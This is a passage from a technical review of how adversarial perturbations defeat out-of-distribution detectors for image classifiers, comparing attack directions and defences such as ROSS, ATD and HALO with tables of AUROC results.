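| ALOE | 99.76 | 98.95 | 98.34 | 91.26 |

The traffic-sign detectors held up better, but the AUROC for the maximum softmax probability still fell to 26.11% with a budget of 2/255 and to 6.39% with 4/255. ALOE still reached 89.52% at 4/255. On CIFAR-100, the smallest budget reduced the AUROC for outlier exposure from 87.73% to 2.94% and for ALOE from 83.72% to 61.20%.

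All of the figures for performance under attack come from tests that perturbed both the normal images and the outliers. They show that the two kinds of attack together can ruin a detector, but not how much of the damage comes from false alarms.

Even a test that perturbs only normal images can understate the problem if it reports only AUROC or FPR95, because neither measures how many normal images are rejected at the original threshold. In the earlier example, eighteen of the twenty normal images scored 0.05 and the other two scored 0.30 and 0.65, while the four outliers scored 0.10, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. Suppose an attack raises every normal score by 0.30. With τ still at 0.30, the detector now rejects all twenty normal images. AUROC falls only from 96% to 70%, and the share of accepted outliers stays at 25%, because neither the outliers' scores nor the threshold has changed. If the tester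 resets τ to accept nineteen of the twenty altered images, τ rises to 0.60 and the detector accepts two of the four outliers, so FPR95 is 50%.

### Which direction is easier?

False alarms are probably harder to cause than missed outliers, because an outlier passes if any one class gets a high enough logit, while making a normal image look unfamiliar may require the attacker to lower several logits at once. Dietterich and Guyer predicted this for detectors that rely on familiarity, which identify a new kind of object only by the absence of learned features.

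*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen et al., 2023) tested the prediction by running the two attacks separately. In open-set recognition, the outliers are object classes the classifier wasn't trained on. Here the classifier learned 20 classes of TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, and the other 180 classes served as outliers. The detector scored each image by its highest logit and had an AUROC of 0.83 on clean images.

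The "false novelty" attack (ID→OOD) makes a normal input look like an outlier by reducing the length of its whole logit vector, since lowering only the highest logit might let another take its place. The "false familiarity" attack (OOD→ID) makes an outlier look normal by raising its highest logit.

A single gradient step cut the AUROC to 0.12 for false familiarity, with a budget of 0.07, and to 0.34 for false novelty, with a budget of 0.04. The iterative attacks give a fairer comparison because both used a budget of 0.07. They cut the AUROC to 0.01 for false familiarity and 0.06 for false novelty. False familiarity was easier to cause, as predicted, but an AUROC of 0.06 still means the ranking was almost completely reversed.

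The order changed when the attacker did not know which images were normal and applied the same attack to all of them. An attacker who tampers with a camera's whole video feed might be in this position. Raising every image's highest logit left the ranking largely intact, because it made both normal images and outliers look more familiar. Lowering the logits damaged the ranking more, because the scores of normal images tended to fall further than those of outliers.

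That result concerns the ranking of scores, but a deployed detector uses a fixed threshold. In Enevoldsen and colleagues' test, the attack that raised all the logits could lift the median score above the 99th percentile of the original scores. A threshold set beforehand to accept 95% of normal images would then accept at least half of all images, including outliers, even though the AUROC had barely changed. An attack that looks weak by AUROC could therefore still get many mailboxes accepted.

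The experiment used one dataset, one network architecture and mainly one score, so the order may differ elsewhere. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) found that an attacker who can only submit images and read the outputs needed notably fewer attempts to lower a classifier's confidence by 10 percentage points than to raise it by the same amount. Part of this difference comes from the softmax function, because the test images started at about 80% or 90% confidence. Moving from 80% to 90% requires raising the top class's log-odds by 0.81, while moving from 80% to 70% requires lowering them by only 0.54. The test also used only normal images, so it does not show how easily an attacker could raise the confidence of an outlier.

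### Why resistance in one direction need not carry over

Stoica and colleagues also attack normal images and outliers separately, using 40 steps of PGD. Their scores are high for normal inputs, so their PGD-min attack lowers the scores of normal images to cause false alarms, while PGD-max raises the scores of outliers so that the detector accepts them.

Two of the detectors that Stoica and colleagues tested, ODIN and PRO, make small changes to an image before scoring it. ODIN changes the image to raise its score, because normal images tend to gain more than outliers. PRO changes it to lower the score, because outliers tend to lose more. The researchers argue that this gives each detector some protection against attacks that push the score in the same direction, so ODIN should resist PGD-max and PRO should resist PGD-min.

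Suppose an attacker lowers a normal image's score from 0.9 to 0.4, below an unaltered outlier's 0.5. The attack has already used up most of the possible decrease, so PRO can lower the normal image's score only to 0.35. It lowers the outlier's score to 0.2, so the normal image ranks higher again. If the attacker instead raises the outlier's score to 0.95, PRO's small changes may not be enough to bring it back below the normal image's score.

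The table gives AUROC in percent at a budget of 4/255, averaged over the outlier datasets. The fDBD score estimates how far an image's features lie from the classifier's decision boundaries. PRO and ROSS are both applied to this score here.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, normal images attacked | CIFAR-10, outliers attacked | CIFAR-100, normal images attacked | CIFAR-100, outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
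| Maximum softmax probability | 48.73 | 25.06 | 32.40 | 21.83 |
| ODIN | 50.43 | 25.85 | 27.76 | 31.36 |
| fDBD | 58.89 | 43.52 | 32.94 | 30.40 |
| PRO with fDBD | 72.38 | 47.59 | 38.82 | 28.38 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 74.34 | 74.58 | 57.13 | 58.48 |

The CIFAR-100 results fit the explanation. Adding PRO to fDBD helped when the attacker perturbed normal images, but made detection slightly worse when he perturbed outliers. Compared with the maximum softmax probability, ODIN did the reverse. (The paper's prose swaps ODIN's two CIFAR-100 values, and the ones given here are from its table.)

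The explanation fits the CIFAR-10 results less well. ODIN hardly differed from the maximum softmax probability under either attack, and its AUROC was about half as high against PGD-max, which it should resist, as against PGD-min. As the explanation predicts, PRO helped more against PGD-min when added to fDBD. But when added to GEN, with a budget of 2/255, it helped more against PGD-max, raising the AUROC from 56.93% to 73.01%, compared with an increase from 72.01% to 81.80% against PGD-min. The direction of a detector's own changes is therefore not enough to predict which attack it will resist, so a tester has to measure its performance against both.

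ROSS, the method that Stoica and colleagues propose, does not push the score in either direction. It makes 25 copies of the image, adds random noise to each and takes the median of their scores, M. It also computes the median absolute deviation, D, which measures how much the scores vary. If M is no higher than a threshold S₉₅, which 95% of normal validation images exceed, the final score is simply M. Above that threshold, the final score is

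S₉₅ + (M − S₉₅) × (1 + λ/D),

where λ is 0.05 in the main tests. The extra term rewards stable scores, which are more typical of normal images. For example, if S₉₅ is 0.6 and M is 0.8, the final score is 1.0 when D is 0.05, but 1.8 when D is 0.01.

ROSS's results in the table are nearly equal in the two directions, but this balance depends on the amount of noise. With GEN as the underlying score, CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a budget of 8/255, the AUROC was 56.85% against PGD-min and 54.32% against PGD-max. With a quarter of the noise, it was 44.82% and 18.94%. But the larger amount of noise reduced the AUROC on clean images from 91.15% to 84.72%.

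The main attacks followed the gradient of the underlying score rather than ROSS's final score. Stoica and colleagues also tried attacking ROSS itself, using gradients averaged over random noise, and found this attack weaker. A better attack on the complete method might still lower the figures, and the reported AUROC on CIFAR-100, about 58%, is already not far above guessing.

### Are there cheaper ways to cause a rejection?

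In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object to much of the research on small perturbations because attackers can use simpler methods. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow down in the wind, so designers already have to make cars safe at junctions where the sign is missing. An attacker who can reach the car could also cover its camera with tape.

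Attackers may prefer subtle changes because they are harder to notice and trace. Gilmer and colleagues accept that such changes may give an attacker better deniability or let him use the attack for longer before anyone detects it. But they looked for a real system in which the change had to be completely indistinguishable and found no compelling example. These advantages do not show that attackers would keep within a budget as tight as 1/255.

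For a single attack on one junction, the objection seems right, because a bag only has to stay in place until the next car arrives. A subtle change is more useful to an attacker who wants the false alarms to continue for weeks. People would soon remove a bag, but they might leave a faint pattern on a sign if the sign is still readable. In the hospital example, staff would probably investigate a batch of corrupted files, but they could mistake slightly altered records for difficult cases.

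Persistent false alarms could also lead an operator to raise the threshold τ. In the example with twenty normal images, raising it far enough to accept nineteen of the altered ones increased the number of accepted outliers from one to two. An attacker could therefore cause false alarms on stop signs to make the detector more likely to accept a mailbox later. A bag over a sign is much less likely to have this effect, because anyone who looks at the image can see why the detector rejected it.

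## What changes when normal inputs and outliers are both attacked?

A two-sided attack perturbs every test input against its true status. The tester raises the OOD scores of normal inputs, such as stop signs, lowers the scores of outliers, such as mailboxes, and only then compares them. Chen and colleagues graded detectors this way with a budget of 1/255. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, write both attacks as one rule. With the projection Π back to the allowed set, it is

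xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · s · sign(∇g(xₜ))),

where s is +1 for a normal input and −1 for an outlier. Whoever runs the attack must therefore know which inputs are which.

The two-sided AUROC is the chance that a random outlier still scores higher than a random normal input after both have moved:

Pr over a ~ P, b ~ Q of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of g(b + δ) > max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of g(a + δ) ].

When normal inputs and outliers are both attacked, the AUROC can't be higher than under either attack alone, provided the search finds the true extremes, because adding a second attack can't make the two groups easier to tell apart. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports the lowest AUROC when both were attacked.

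### Two points on a line

Suppose each input x is a single number and its OOD score is g(x) = x. There is one normal input at 0 and one outlier at 1, and the attacker may move an input by up to 0.6.

| Attack | Normal score | Outlier score | AUROC | FPR95, threshold reset | False alarm at τ = 0.5 | Outlier accepted at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% | no | no |
| ID→OOD | 0.6 | 1 | 100% | 0% | yes | no |
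| OOD→ID | 0 | 0.4 | 100% | 0% | no | yes |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0% | 100% | yes | yes |

If only the normal input or only the outlier is attacked, the outlier is still scored as more anomalous. Attacking both reverses the order, and AUROC falls from 100% to 0%. A single attack would need a budget of more than 1 to do the same. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) calls the two-sided test much harder because the budget "has effectively been doubled".

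If the developer fixed the threshold τ at 0.5 before the attack, each attack already succeeds alone, and combining them raises neither error rate. The false-alarm rate depends only on the normal inputs and τ, and the rate of accepted outliers depends only on the outliers and τ. Chen and colleagues define detection error as the average of these two rates, so it would be the same if two attackers worked separately, one altering normal inputs and the other altering outliers.

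FPR95 behaves like AUROC here because the tester resets the threshold after the attack, an adjustment that a deployed detector does not get.

A developer can still learn something about fixed thresholds from the two-sided AUROC. Setting τ at 0.7 defeats the attack on the normal input, and setting it at 0.3 defeats the attack on the outlier, so both one-sided AUROCs are 100%. But no single value of τ defeats both attacks. On a whole dataset, a tester could measure the shares of perturbed normal inputs and perturbed outliers that the detector rejects at every threshold, then plot the second share against the first. The area under that curve is the two-sided AUROC.

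### How far apart must normal inputs and outliers be?

A better score would not help the detector in this example, because the two points are too close together. Let a be a normal input and b an outlier with ‖a − b‖ ≤ 2ε, and let m = (a + b)/2 be their midpoint. Then m lies at a distance of ‖a − b‖/2 ≤ ε from each of them, so the attacker can turn either one into m. No detector can be right on the whole ε-ball around both points, because it would have to accept m as a perturbed version of a and reject it as a perturbed version of b. The argument holds for any norm, and with images m is a valid image, since each of its pixel values lies between those of a and b.

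In the example, the points are 1 apart and 2ε is 1.2, so the attacker can move both inputs to 0.5, where they get the same score whatever g is. AUROC counts a tie as half, so no detector could get above 50% on this pair.

If every normal input lies more than 2ε from every outlier, a perfect detector exists in principle. Let g(x) be the distance from x to the nearest normal input, and set τ = ε. A perturbed normal input has moved at most ε, so the detector accepts it. A perturbed outlier started more than 2ε from every normal input and has also moved at most ε, so it remains more than ε away and the detector rejects it. To build this detector, a developer would have to know every possible normal input, but a network learns only from a sample.

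When the attacker perturbs only the outliers, a separation of more than ε between normal inputs and outliers is enough. Perturbing the normal inputs as well doubles the required separation.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the condition fails only if some photograph of a stop sign and some photograph of a mailbox differ by at most 16/255, about 6% of the range, in every pixel value. Photographs of different things rarely match that closely, so this limit probably doesn't explain the failures below, although that depends on the measured distances between image classes.

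### The 2022 re-evaluation

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argued that earlier defences had passed weak tests. Some evaluations used perturbation budgets as small as 1/255, some left the normal images unperturbed, and some measured detection under attacks aimed at the classifier instead of the detector. OSAD, a defence that adds denoising layers to the network, was evaluated in the last way. Its detection AUROC was 81.3% under attacks on the classifier but 54.4% under attacks on the detection score.

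Azizmalayeri and colleagues therefore ran PGD end to end, following the gradient of the OOD score back to the pixels, with a budget of up to 8/255. They plotted separate curves for attacks on normal images, on outliers and on both. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over eight outlier datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. OpenMax is a score that recalibrates the class probabilities to allow for an unknown class. HAT (helper-based adversarial training) is designed to lose less accuracy on clean images than other adversarial training. The 4/255 column comes from the paper's appendix.

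| Detector | Clean | Normal images attacked, 8/255 | Outliers attacked, 8/255 | Both attacked, 4/255 | Both attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, OpenMax | 80.5 | 46.8 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 20.8 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 63.3 | 41.5 |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 82.7 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 53.5 | 25.1 |
| ALOE, maximum softmax probability | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 37.3 | 28.7 |
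| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 88.3 | 69.3 |

When both normal inputs and outliers were attacked at 8/255, every earlier method fell below chance, and HAT did best at 41.5%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues say that almost all the defences do worse than random, but that depends partly on which inputs are attacked. HAT, OSAD and ALOE all stay slightly above 50% when the attacker perturbs only one of the two.

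If attacking both sides were exactly equivalent to doubling the budget, attacking both at 4/255 would do as much damage as attacking one at 8/255. In the table, this is nearly true for HAT, with 63.3% when both sides are attacked and 61.3% and 64.8% when only one is. The rows for OSAD and ordinary adversarial training agree about as well. For ALOE and the Vision Transformer, attacking both sides at half the budget does far more damage. The likely reason is that extra budget on one side barely moves the scores any further, while an attack on the other side still has its full effect. In Azizmalayeri and colleagues' appendix, attacking only normal images lowered ALOE to 66.7% at 4/255 and to 66.4% at 8/255.

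Which detector looks better can also depend on which images are attacked. On the same HAT network, relative Mahalanobis distance beat maximum softmax probability when the attack changed only normal images (60.2% against 56.0%) or only outliers (60.6% against 54.8%), but lost when the attack changed both (25.8% against 32.5%). Stoica and colleagues test the two directions separately and claim "symmetric robustness" for ROSS, but similar results in the two directions would not show how a detector performs when both sets of scores shift.

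ATD, the defence that Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose, uses a HAT network to turn each image into features and a generator to produce synthetic features meant to resemble those of normal images. A discriminator learns to separate normal images from both the synthetic features and a set of real auxiliary outliers, here photographs of food. During training, PGD perturbs the normal images and the food, but not the synthetic features, since the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator. Most of the robustness comes from the feature network. When normal images and outliers were both attacked, AUROC was 2.9% with an ordinary feature network and 51.1% with the HAT network but no adversarial training of the discriminator.

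The results behind the 69.3% average vary widely. ATD scored 90.2% when the outliers were handwritten digits and 47.0% when they came from TinyImageNet. The average excludes CIFAR-100, on which ATD scored 38.0%. A stronger combination of four attacks lowered the average only slightly, to 68.8%.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also trained small networks on points in a plane. When they perturbed only the outliers during training, the boundary fit more tightly around the normal points, so smaller perturbations could push those points across it. They concluded that robustness for normal points and robustness for outliers "may be at odds". By the 2ε condition, this conflict is unavoidable only if the perturbation balls around normal points and outliers overlap. Otherwise it comes from what the network learns, and better training could in principle remove it.

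### HALO's toy model

Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, built an example in the plane where perfect robustness is possible. Two squares hold the normal classes and two more hold the outliers. Each is 3 units wide:

- class 0: x from 0 to 3, y from 1.5 to 4.5
- class 1: x from −3 to 0, y from −4.5 to −1.5
- outliers: x from −7 to −4 with y from 4 to 7, and x from 4 to 7 with y from −7 to −4

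The ℓ∞ budget ε is 1.5. The nearest outliers are 4 units from a normal class, more than the 3 units the 2ε condition requires. The two normal classes are exactly 3 units apart, so their perturbed regions just touch.

The researchers trained the same small network in four ways, on 1,000 random points from each class and 1,000 from the outlier squares. The detector accepts a point when the network's top probability is high enough.

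1. With outlier exposure alone, the network classified and detected every clean point correctly, but an attacker could push some points across both boundaries.
2. Adding perturbed normal points made the network classify the whole region around each class correctly. Some points within reach of the outliers still passed as normal.
3. Adding perturbed outliers instead protected the outliers and left the normal points exposed.
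4. Adding both gave the right answer on every point an attacker could reach.

In this example, making classification robust does not make detection robust, and protecting only normal inputs or only outliers does not protect the other. Training is easier here than it is for an image detector, because the network trains on the same outliers it will later have to detect, while an image detector has to handle kinds of outlier it has never seen.

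HALO turns the fourth scheme into a training method for images. For a normal image x with label y, the network minimises

CE(f(x), y) + β₁ · max over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) + a helper term,

and for an auxiliary outlier it minimises

KL(f(x), U) + β₂ · max over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)).

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and U is the uniform distribution. The leading terms train the model to be confident on normal images and uncertain on outliers. The terms with β penalize the model if any permitted perturbation changes its output much. These terms come from TRADES, a method for training robust classifiers.

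The helper term, taken from HAT, moves the image twice as far as the attack did, to x + 2δ, and trains the network to give it the label that an ordinary classifier gives to x + δ. The network then no longer has to keep predicting the original label far beyond the attack budget, which would reduce its accuracy on clean images.

### HALO's results

Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared HALO with six other methods, using 40-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. The table gives AUROC in percent, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers.

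| Method | Clean | ID→OOD | OOD→ID | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 90.63 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| ATOM | 91.39 | 3.33 | 49.76 | 0.11 |
| TRADES | 71.74 | 57.33 | 58.60 | 44.45 |
| ALOE | 73.78 | 50.80 | 53.70 | 31.93 |
| OSAD | 74.54 | 51.77 | 54.86 | 33.23 |
| ATD | 80.11 | 53.64 | 60.49 | 34.95 |
| HALO | 83.44 | 66.86 | 67.51 | 48.85 |

ATOM shows how much a test that attacks only one side can miss. Like the third scheme in the toy model, its training perturbs only outliers. It has the best clean score in the table, but its AUROC falls to 49.76%, no better than guessing, when only outliers are attacked, and to 3.33%, an almost completely reversed ranking, when only normal images are attacked.

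TRADES fits the toy model less well. It is trained without outliers, yet it partly resists both attacks and comes second in the two-sided test. CIFAR-100 images look much like CIFAR-10 images, so stability learned around one set may extend to the other. ALOE trains on both kinds of perturbed image and still does worse than TRADES, so training on both is not enough by itself.

HALO is the best method here under every attack, but its AUROC is still just under 50% when normal inputs and outliers are both attacked. It also performs worse than outlier exposure on clean images, with an FPR95 of 57.33% compared with 36.92%.

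Part of HALO's lead over ATD comes from the training data. ATD originally used a feature network trained on a large set of extra images, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues removed to make the comparison fair. When they gave both methods the extra images and trained for longer, the two-sided gap on CIFAR-100 shrank from 13.90 points to 4.73, with HALO at 49.39% and ATD at 44.66%. Attacks that did not use HALO's own gradients did less damage than PGD, which suggests that a lack of useful gradients did not cause PGD's failures.

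HALO's results vary a great deal with the data:

| Normal data | Outliers | Clean | ID→OOD | OOD→ID | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 90.68 | 76.27 | 76.70 | 57.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.59 | 80.94 | 82.33 | 61.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 96.06 | 85.40 | 87.44 | 70.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | 92.33 | 82.36 | 89.02 | 77.10 |
| German traffic signs | Textures | 99.75 | 98.32 | 98.33 | 94.25 |
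| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 68.17 | 42.54 | 43.04 | 24.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.45 | 54.85 | 54.40 | 31.37 |
| TinyImageNet, budget 2/255 | CIFAR-10 | 60.90 | 46.78 | 46.33 | 33.35 |

The traffic-sign results look encouraging for the car, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite them in suggesting HALO as a strong choice for real applications. But the outliers in that test were pictures of surfaces and patterns, which look nothing like signs. A mailbox on the same street would be harder to tell apart from a sign. On CIFAR-10, HALO led except when the outliers were handwritten digits, where ATD reached 95.46% with both normal inputs and outliers attacked.

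With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, no method got above 34% in the two-sided test on any outlier set. Against CIFAR-10 outliers, plain TRADES beat HALO under all three attacks and reached 31.87% when both sides were perturbed. Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that a detector that flags every input would score 50% in every case. Attacks can't affect such a detector because it ignores its input, so 50% is a severe standard for a two-sided test. Still, an operator can't rely much on a method that scores below 50% under attack.

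The large number of classes explains only a small part of the decline. When the researchers kept just 25 of CIFAR-100's classes, HALO's two-sided AUROC against CIFAR-10 rose from 24.05% to 30.68%. They suspect that the dataset's size or variety matters more.

Mirzaei and Mathis report much higher figures for a method called AROS, which trains a network whose internal state evolves over time like a physical system. The state tends to settle at one stable point for normal inputs and another for outliers, so a small disturbance should die away. Instead of auxiliary outlier images, AROS uses artificial features drawn from regions where normal features are rare. Under a two-sided attack with 1,000 PGD steps at 8/255, they report an AUROC of 80.1% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and 67.0% with the datasets swapped. These are their own measurements, and the HALO comparison did not include AROS,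 so the two sets of numbers come from different tests.

Raising HALO's β₁ relative to β₂ tended to help against attacks on normal images, and the reverse helped against attacks on outliers, but the effect was small. On CIFAR-10, averaged over six outlier datasets, the model tuned for normal images scored 77.99% under attacks on normal images and 80.42% under attacks on outliers, while the model tuned for outliers scored 77.60% and 80.73%. Favouring one kind of robustness within this range of settings therefore lowered the score for the other by less than half a percentage point.

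### Would one attacker do both?

Lyons Keenan and colleagues call the combined scenario "more speculative" than either attack alone. They imagine an attacker who can make clear roads look dangerous to a car and fog look harmless, making the detector's output hard to trust. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* includes the two-sided test in its appendix to show how the scores shift, but describes computing AUROC with only one side perturbed as more reasonable in practice.

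An attacker who controls the camera feed could alter both normal inputs and outliers if he can tell which frames show signs, but he has less reason to. Someone who wants a mailbox to pass as a stop sign gains nothing by altering real stop signs, unless the false alarms lead the operator to raise the threshold τ. In the example on the line, raising τ from 0.5 to 0.6 would mean the attacker only has to move the outlier 0.4 instead of 0.5.

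An operator may not know whether to expect attacks on normal inputs or on outliers, so one threshold has to handle both, even if nobody ever combines them. In HALO's results for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, FPR95 rose from 57.33% to 72.90% when only normal images were attacked, to 73.22% when only outliers were, and to 84.03% when both were. The researchers must have reset the threshold after each attack, because under either definition of FPR95, a threshold fixed in advance would have left the figure unchanged in one of the one-sided tests. The 84.03% figure therefore describes a threshold chosen with both attacks in view. If that threshold holds one kind of error to 5% under attack, the other kind reaches 84%, whether one person carries out both attacks or two people carry out one each.

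HALO did better in the two-sided test with its tuning parameters β₁ and β₂ both set to 6 than with both at 3, but the higher setting did worse under either attack alone. A developer who can rule out one of the attacks, perhaps because nobody can tamper with the real signs, therefore has reason to prefer 3. A developer who must fix a single threshold against both attacks has reason to prefer 6, even if they expect only one attacker at a time.

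## What if the attacker must fool the classifier and the detector together?

In a joint attack, a single perturbation must fool both the classifier f and the detector g. The attacker alters a stop sign so that f gives it another sign's label while g still accepts it. The car then acts on the wrong label, and its fallback never starts. In a two-sided attack, by contrast, each perturbation only has to fool the detector, either by making a stop sign look unfamiliar or by making a mailbox look normal.

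An attacker who perturbs a normal input x with correct label y may want any of three results:

- a wrong label, f(x + δ) ≠ y, whatever g does
- a rejection, g(x + δ) > τ, whatever f does
- a wrong label with acceptance, f(x + δ) ≠ y and g(x + δ) ≤ τ

The first is the ordinary attack on a classifier and the second is the ID→OOD attack. The third is the joint attack, which is a constrained problem:

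maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and g(x + δ) ≤ τ,

where L is the classification loss and x + δ must be a valid image. The attack succeeds if the label at the solution is wrong. The constraint on g removes some of the images the attacker could otherwise use, so a joint attack is never easier than changing the label alone.

An attacker who needs a mailbox to pass as a stop sign in particular has a similar problem with two conditions.

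### Which outcomes count as failures?

The answer depends on whether the system may reject a perturbed stop sign.

| Outcome for a perturbed stop sign | Test of the label only | Test for false alarms only | Whole system, rejection allowed | Whole system, rejection not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, accepted | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Wrong label, accepted | fail | pass | fail | fail |
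| Right label, rejected | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Wrong label, rejected | fail | fail | pass | fail |

A joint attack aims for the second row, the only outcome that counts as a failure when rejection is allowed. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) uses this rule to define "robust risk with detection". A system is robust on an image x if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every perturbed version of x within distance ε. Requiring the system to accept the clean image prevents one that rejects everything from counting as robust.

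Which of the last two columns is appropriate depends on whether the car has a safe fallback for rejected images.

### Why confidence is a poor guard against wrong labels

A detector that uses softmax confidence measures the classifier's highest class probability, regardless of which class it belongs to. Suppose the attacker starts with the stop sign whose logits are 8, 2, 1 and 1, then gradually lowers the stop-sign logit and raises the one for "yield".

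| Stop logit | Yield logit | Label | g(x), 1 minus top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | stop | 0.004 |
| 6 | 4 | stop | 0.13 |
| 5 | 5 | tie | 0.51 |
| 4 | 6 | yield | 0.13 |
| 2 | 8 | yield | 0.004 |

The first and last rows have the same OOD score because swapping two logits doesn't change the top probability. It doesn't change the energy either. With τ at 0.5, the detector rejects the image only when the two logits are nearly tied, so an attacker who pushes the image well past the tie fools both the classifier and the detector.

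An ordinary attack on the label tends to do this by itself, even if the attacker doesn't know that the detector exists. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of a wrong class j is pⱼ, that class's current probability. Once "yield" is ahead, nearly all the upward push goes to its logit, and the classifier becomes more and more confident in the wrong label.

### When the two goals conflict

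Fooling the classifier and a detector that measures distance in feature space can be harder than fooling the classifier alone, because the classifier can choose a class even when the input's features are unlike those of any real member. Suppose f and g both use two internal features, z₁ and z₂. Stop signs average (0, 0) and yield signs average (4, 0). The classifier chooses "yield" when z₁ + z₂ is greater than 2. The OOD score is the distance to the nearer average, and τ is 1. For simplicity, the attacker can change each feature independently by up to a fixed amount.

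| Case | Features | Label | OOD score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stop sign | (0, 0) | stop | 0 | accept |
| Attack on the label, reach 2 | (2, 2) | yield | 2.8 | reject |
| Attack on the label, reach 4 | (4, 4) | yield | 4.0 | reject |
| Joint attack, reach 4 | (4, 0) | yield | 0 | accept |

With a reach of 2, the attacker can change the label but cannot also get the detector to accept the image. Among the points the detector accepts around the stop-sign average, z₁ + z₂ is at most 1.41, which is too low for "yield". The detector also accepts points around the yield average, but that region starts at z₁ = 3, which the attacker cannot reach.

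With a reach of 4, a joint attack exists, but the attack on the label alone does not find it. Raising z₂ makes "yield" more likely, so the label attack raises z₂ as far as the reach allows and ends up far from both averages. A tester who ran only this attack and checked the detector's score would conclude that the system was safe at both reaches.

A joint search can fail too. The straight path from (0, 0) to (4, 0) passes through (2, 0), where the OOD score is 2, so an attack that refuses every step into the rejected region never gets across. Researchers have therefore developed various ways to combine the two objectives. One approach maximises a weighted sum,

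L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · max(0, g(x + δ) − τ),

which lets the search pass through rejected images at a cost. If the weight λ is too small, the attack may end at a rejected image like (4, 4), and if it is too large, the attack may never leave the original label. Other approaches alternate between the goals, working on the label while it is still right and on the OOD score once it is wrong.

### Testing a detector with attacks on the classifier

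The 2022 re-evaluation found that OSAD's detection looked much better under attacks on the label than under attacks on the detector. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* also reports OSAD's classification accuracy under both attacks, and the same measurements for ATD. The normal data are CIFAR-10 images, and all figures are percentages.

| Defence | Measure | Attack on the label | Attack on the detector |
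|---|---|---|---|
| OSAD | Classification accuracy | 41.9 | 77.7 |
| OSAD | Detection AUROC | 81.3 | 54.4 |
| ATD | Classification accuracy | 62.2 | 84.7 |
| ATD | Detection AUROC | 91.8 | 83.7 |

Each attack did much more damage to its own target than to the other attack's target. OSAD's AUROC on clean images was 82.7%, so the attack on the label barely affected detection.

Neither column describes a joint attack. The AUROC figures match those from the test that perturbed only normal images, where the attack on the detector raises their OOD scores to cause false alarms. A joint attacker wants to keep those scores low. Attacking the detector instead of the label fixes the test for false alarms, but a tester still has to search for images that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts.

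In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) attacked only the classifier, then scored the attacked images with 16 post-hoc detectors. They wanted the detectors to reject these images, so AUROC here is the chance that an attacked image gets a higher OOD score than a clean one.

The four attacks were PGD, FGSM, DeepFool and masked PGD. PGD and FGSM, its version with a single gradient step, had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that takes the image across the classifier's decision boundary. Masked PGD alters a random patch, 60 by 60 pixels on ImageNet, with no limit on the size of the change, so the result is visible. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, success rates ranged from 93.33% for FGSM to 100% for DeepFool.

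The table gives AUROC in percent for five of the detectors on that network. The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to similar training images in feature space.

| Score | DeepFool | FGSM | PGD | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 60.76 | 70.45 | 4.08 | 22.21 |
| Energy | 63.79 | 74.42 | 0.12 | 10.64 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.09 | 68.43 | 55.74 | 48.40 |
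| Relative Mahalanobis | 65.11 | 73.33 | 95.23 | 50.99 |
| Mahalanobis | 49.18 | 52.93 | 99.95 | 89.98 |

The first two detectors scored PGD's attacked images as more normal than clean ones. With its threshold set to accept 95% of clean images, the softmax detector accepted 100.00% of the attacked ones. PGD also changed the label 99.97% of the time, so it fooled both the classifier and the detector on practically every image without using the detector.

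The Mahalanobis detector separated the same PGD images from clean ones almost perfectly, as the two-feature example suggests. But it did no better than guessing against DeepFool, which stops near the decision boundary, and hardly better against FGSM, which has the same budget as PGD but usually raises the loss less. Going far past the boundary seems to make an attack harder to detect with a confidence score but easier to detect with a distance score.

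An attacker who knew which detector he faced could pick whichever of the four attacks worked best against it, without designing a new one. On this network, none of the 16 detectors would then have an AUROC above 51%.

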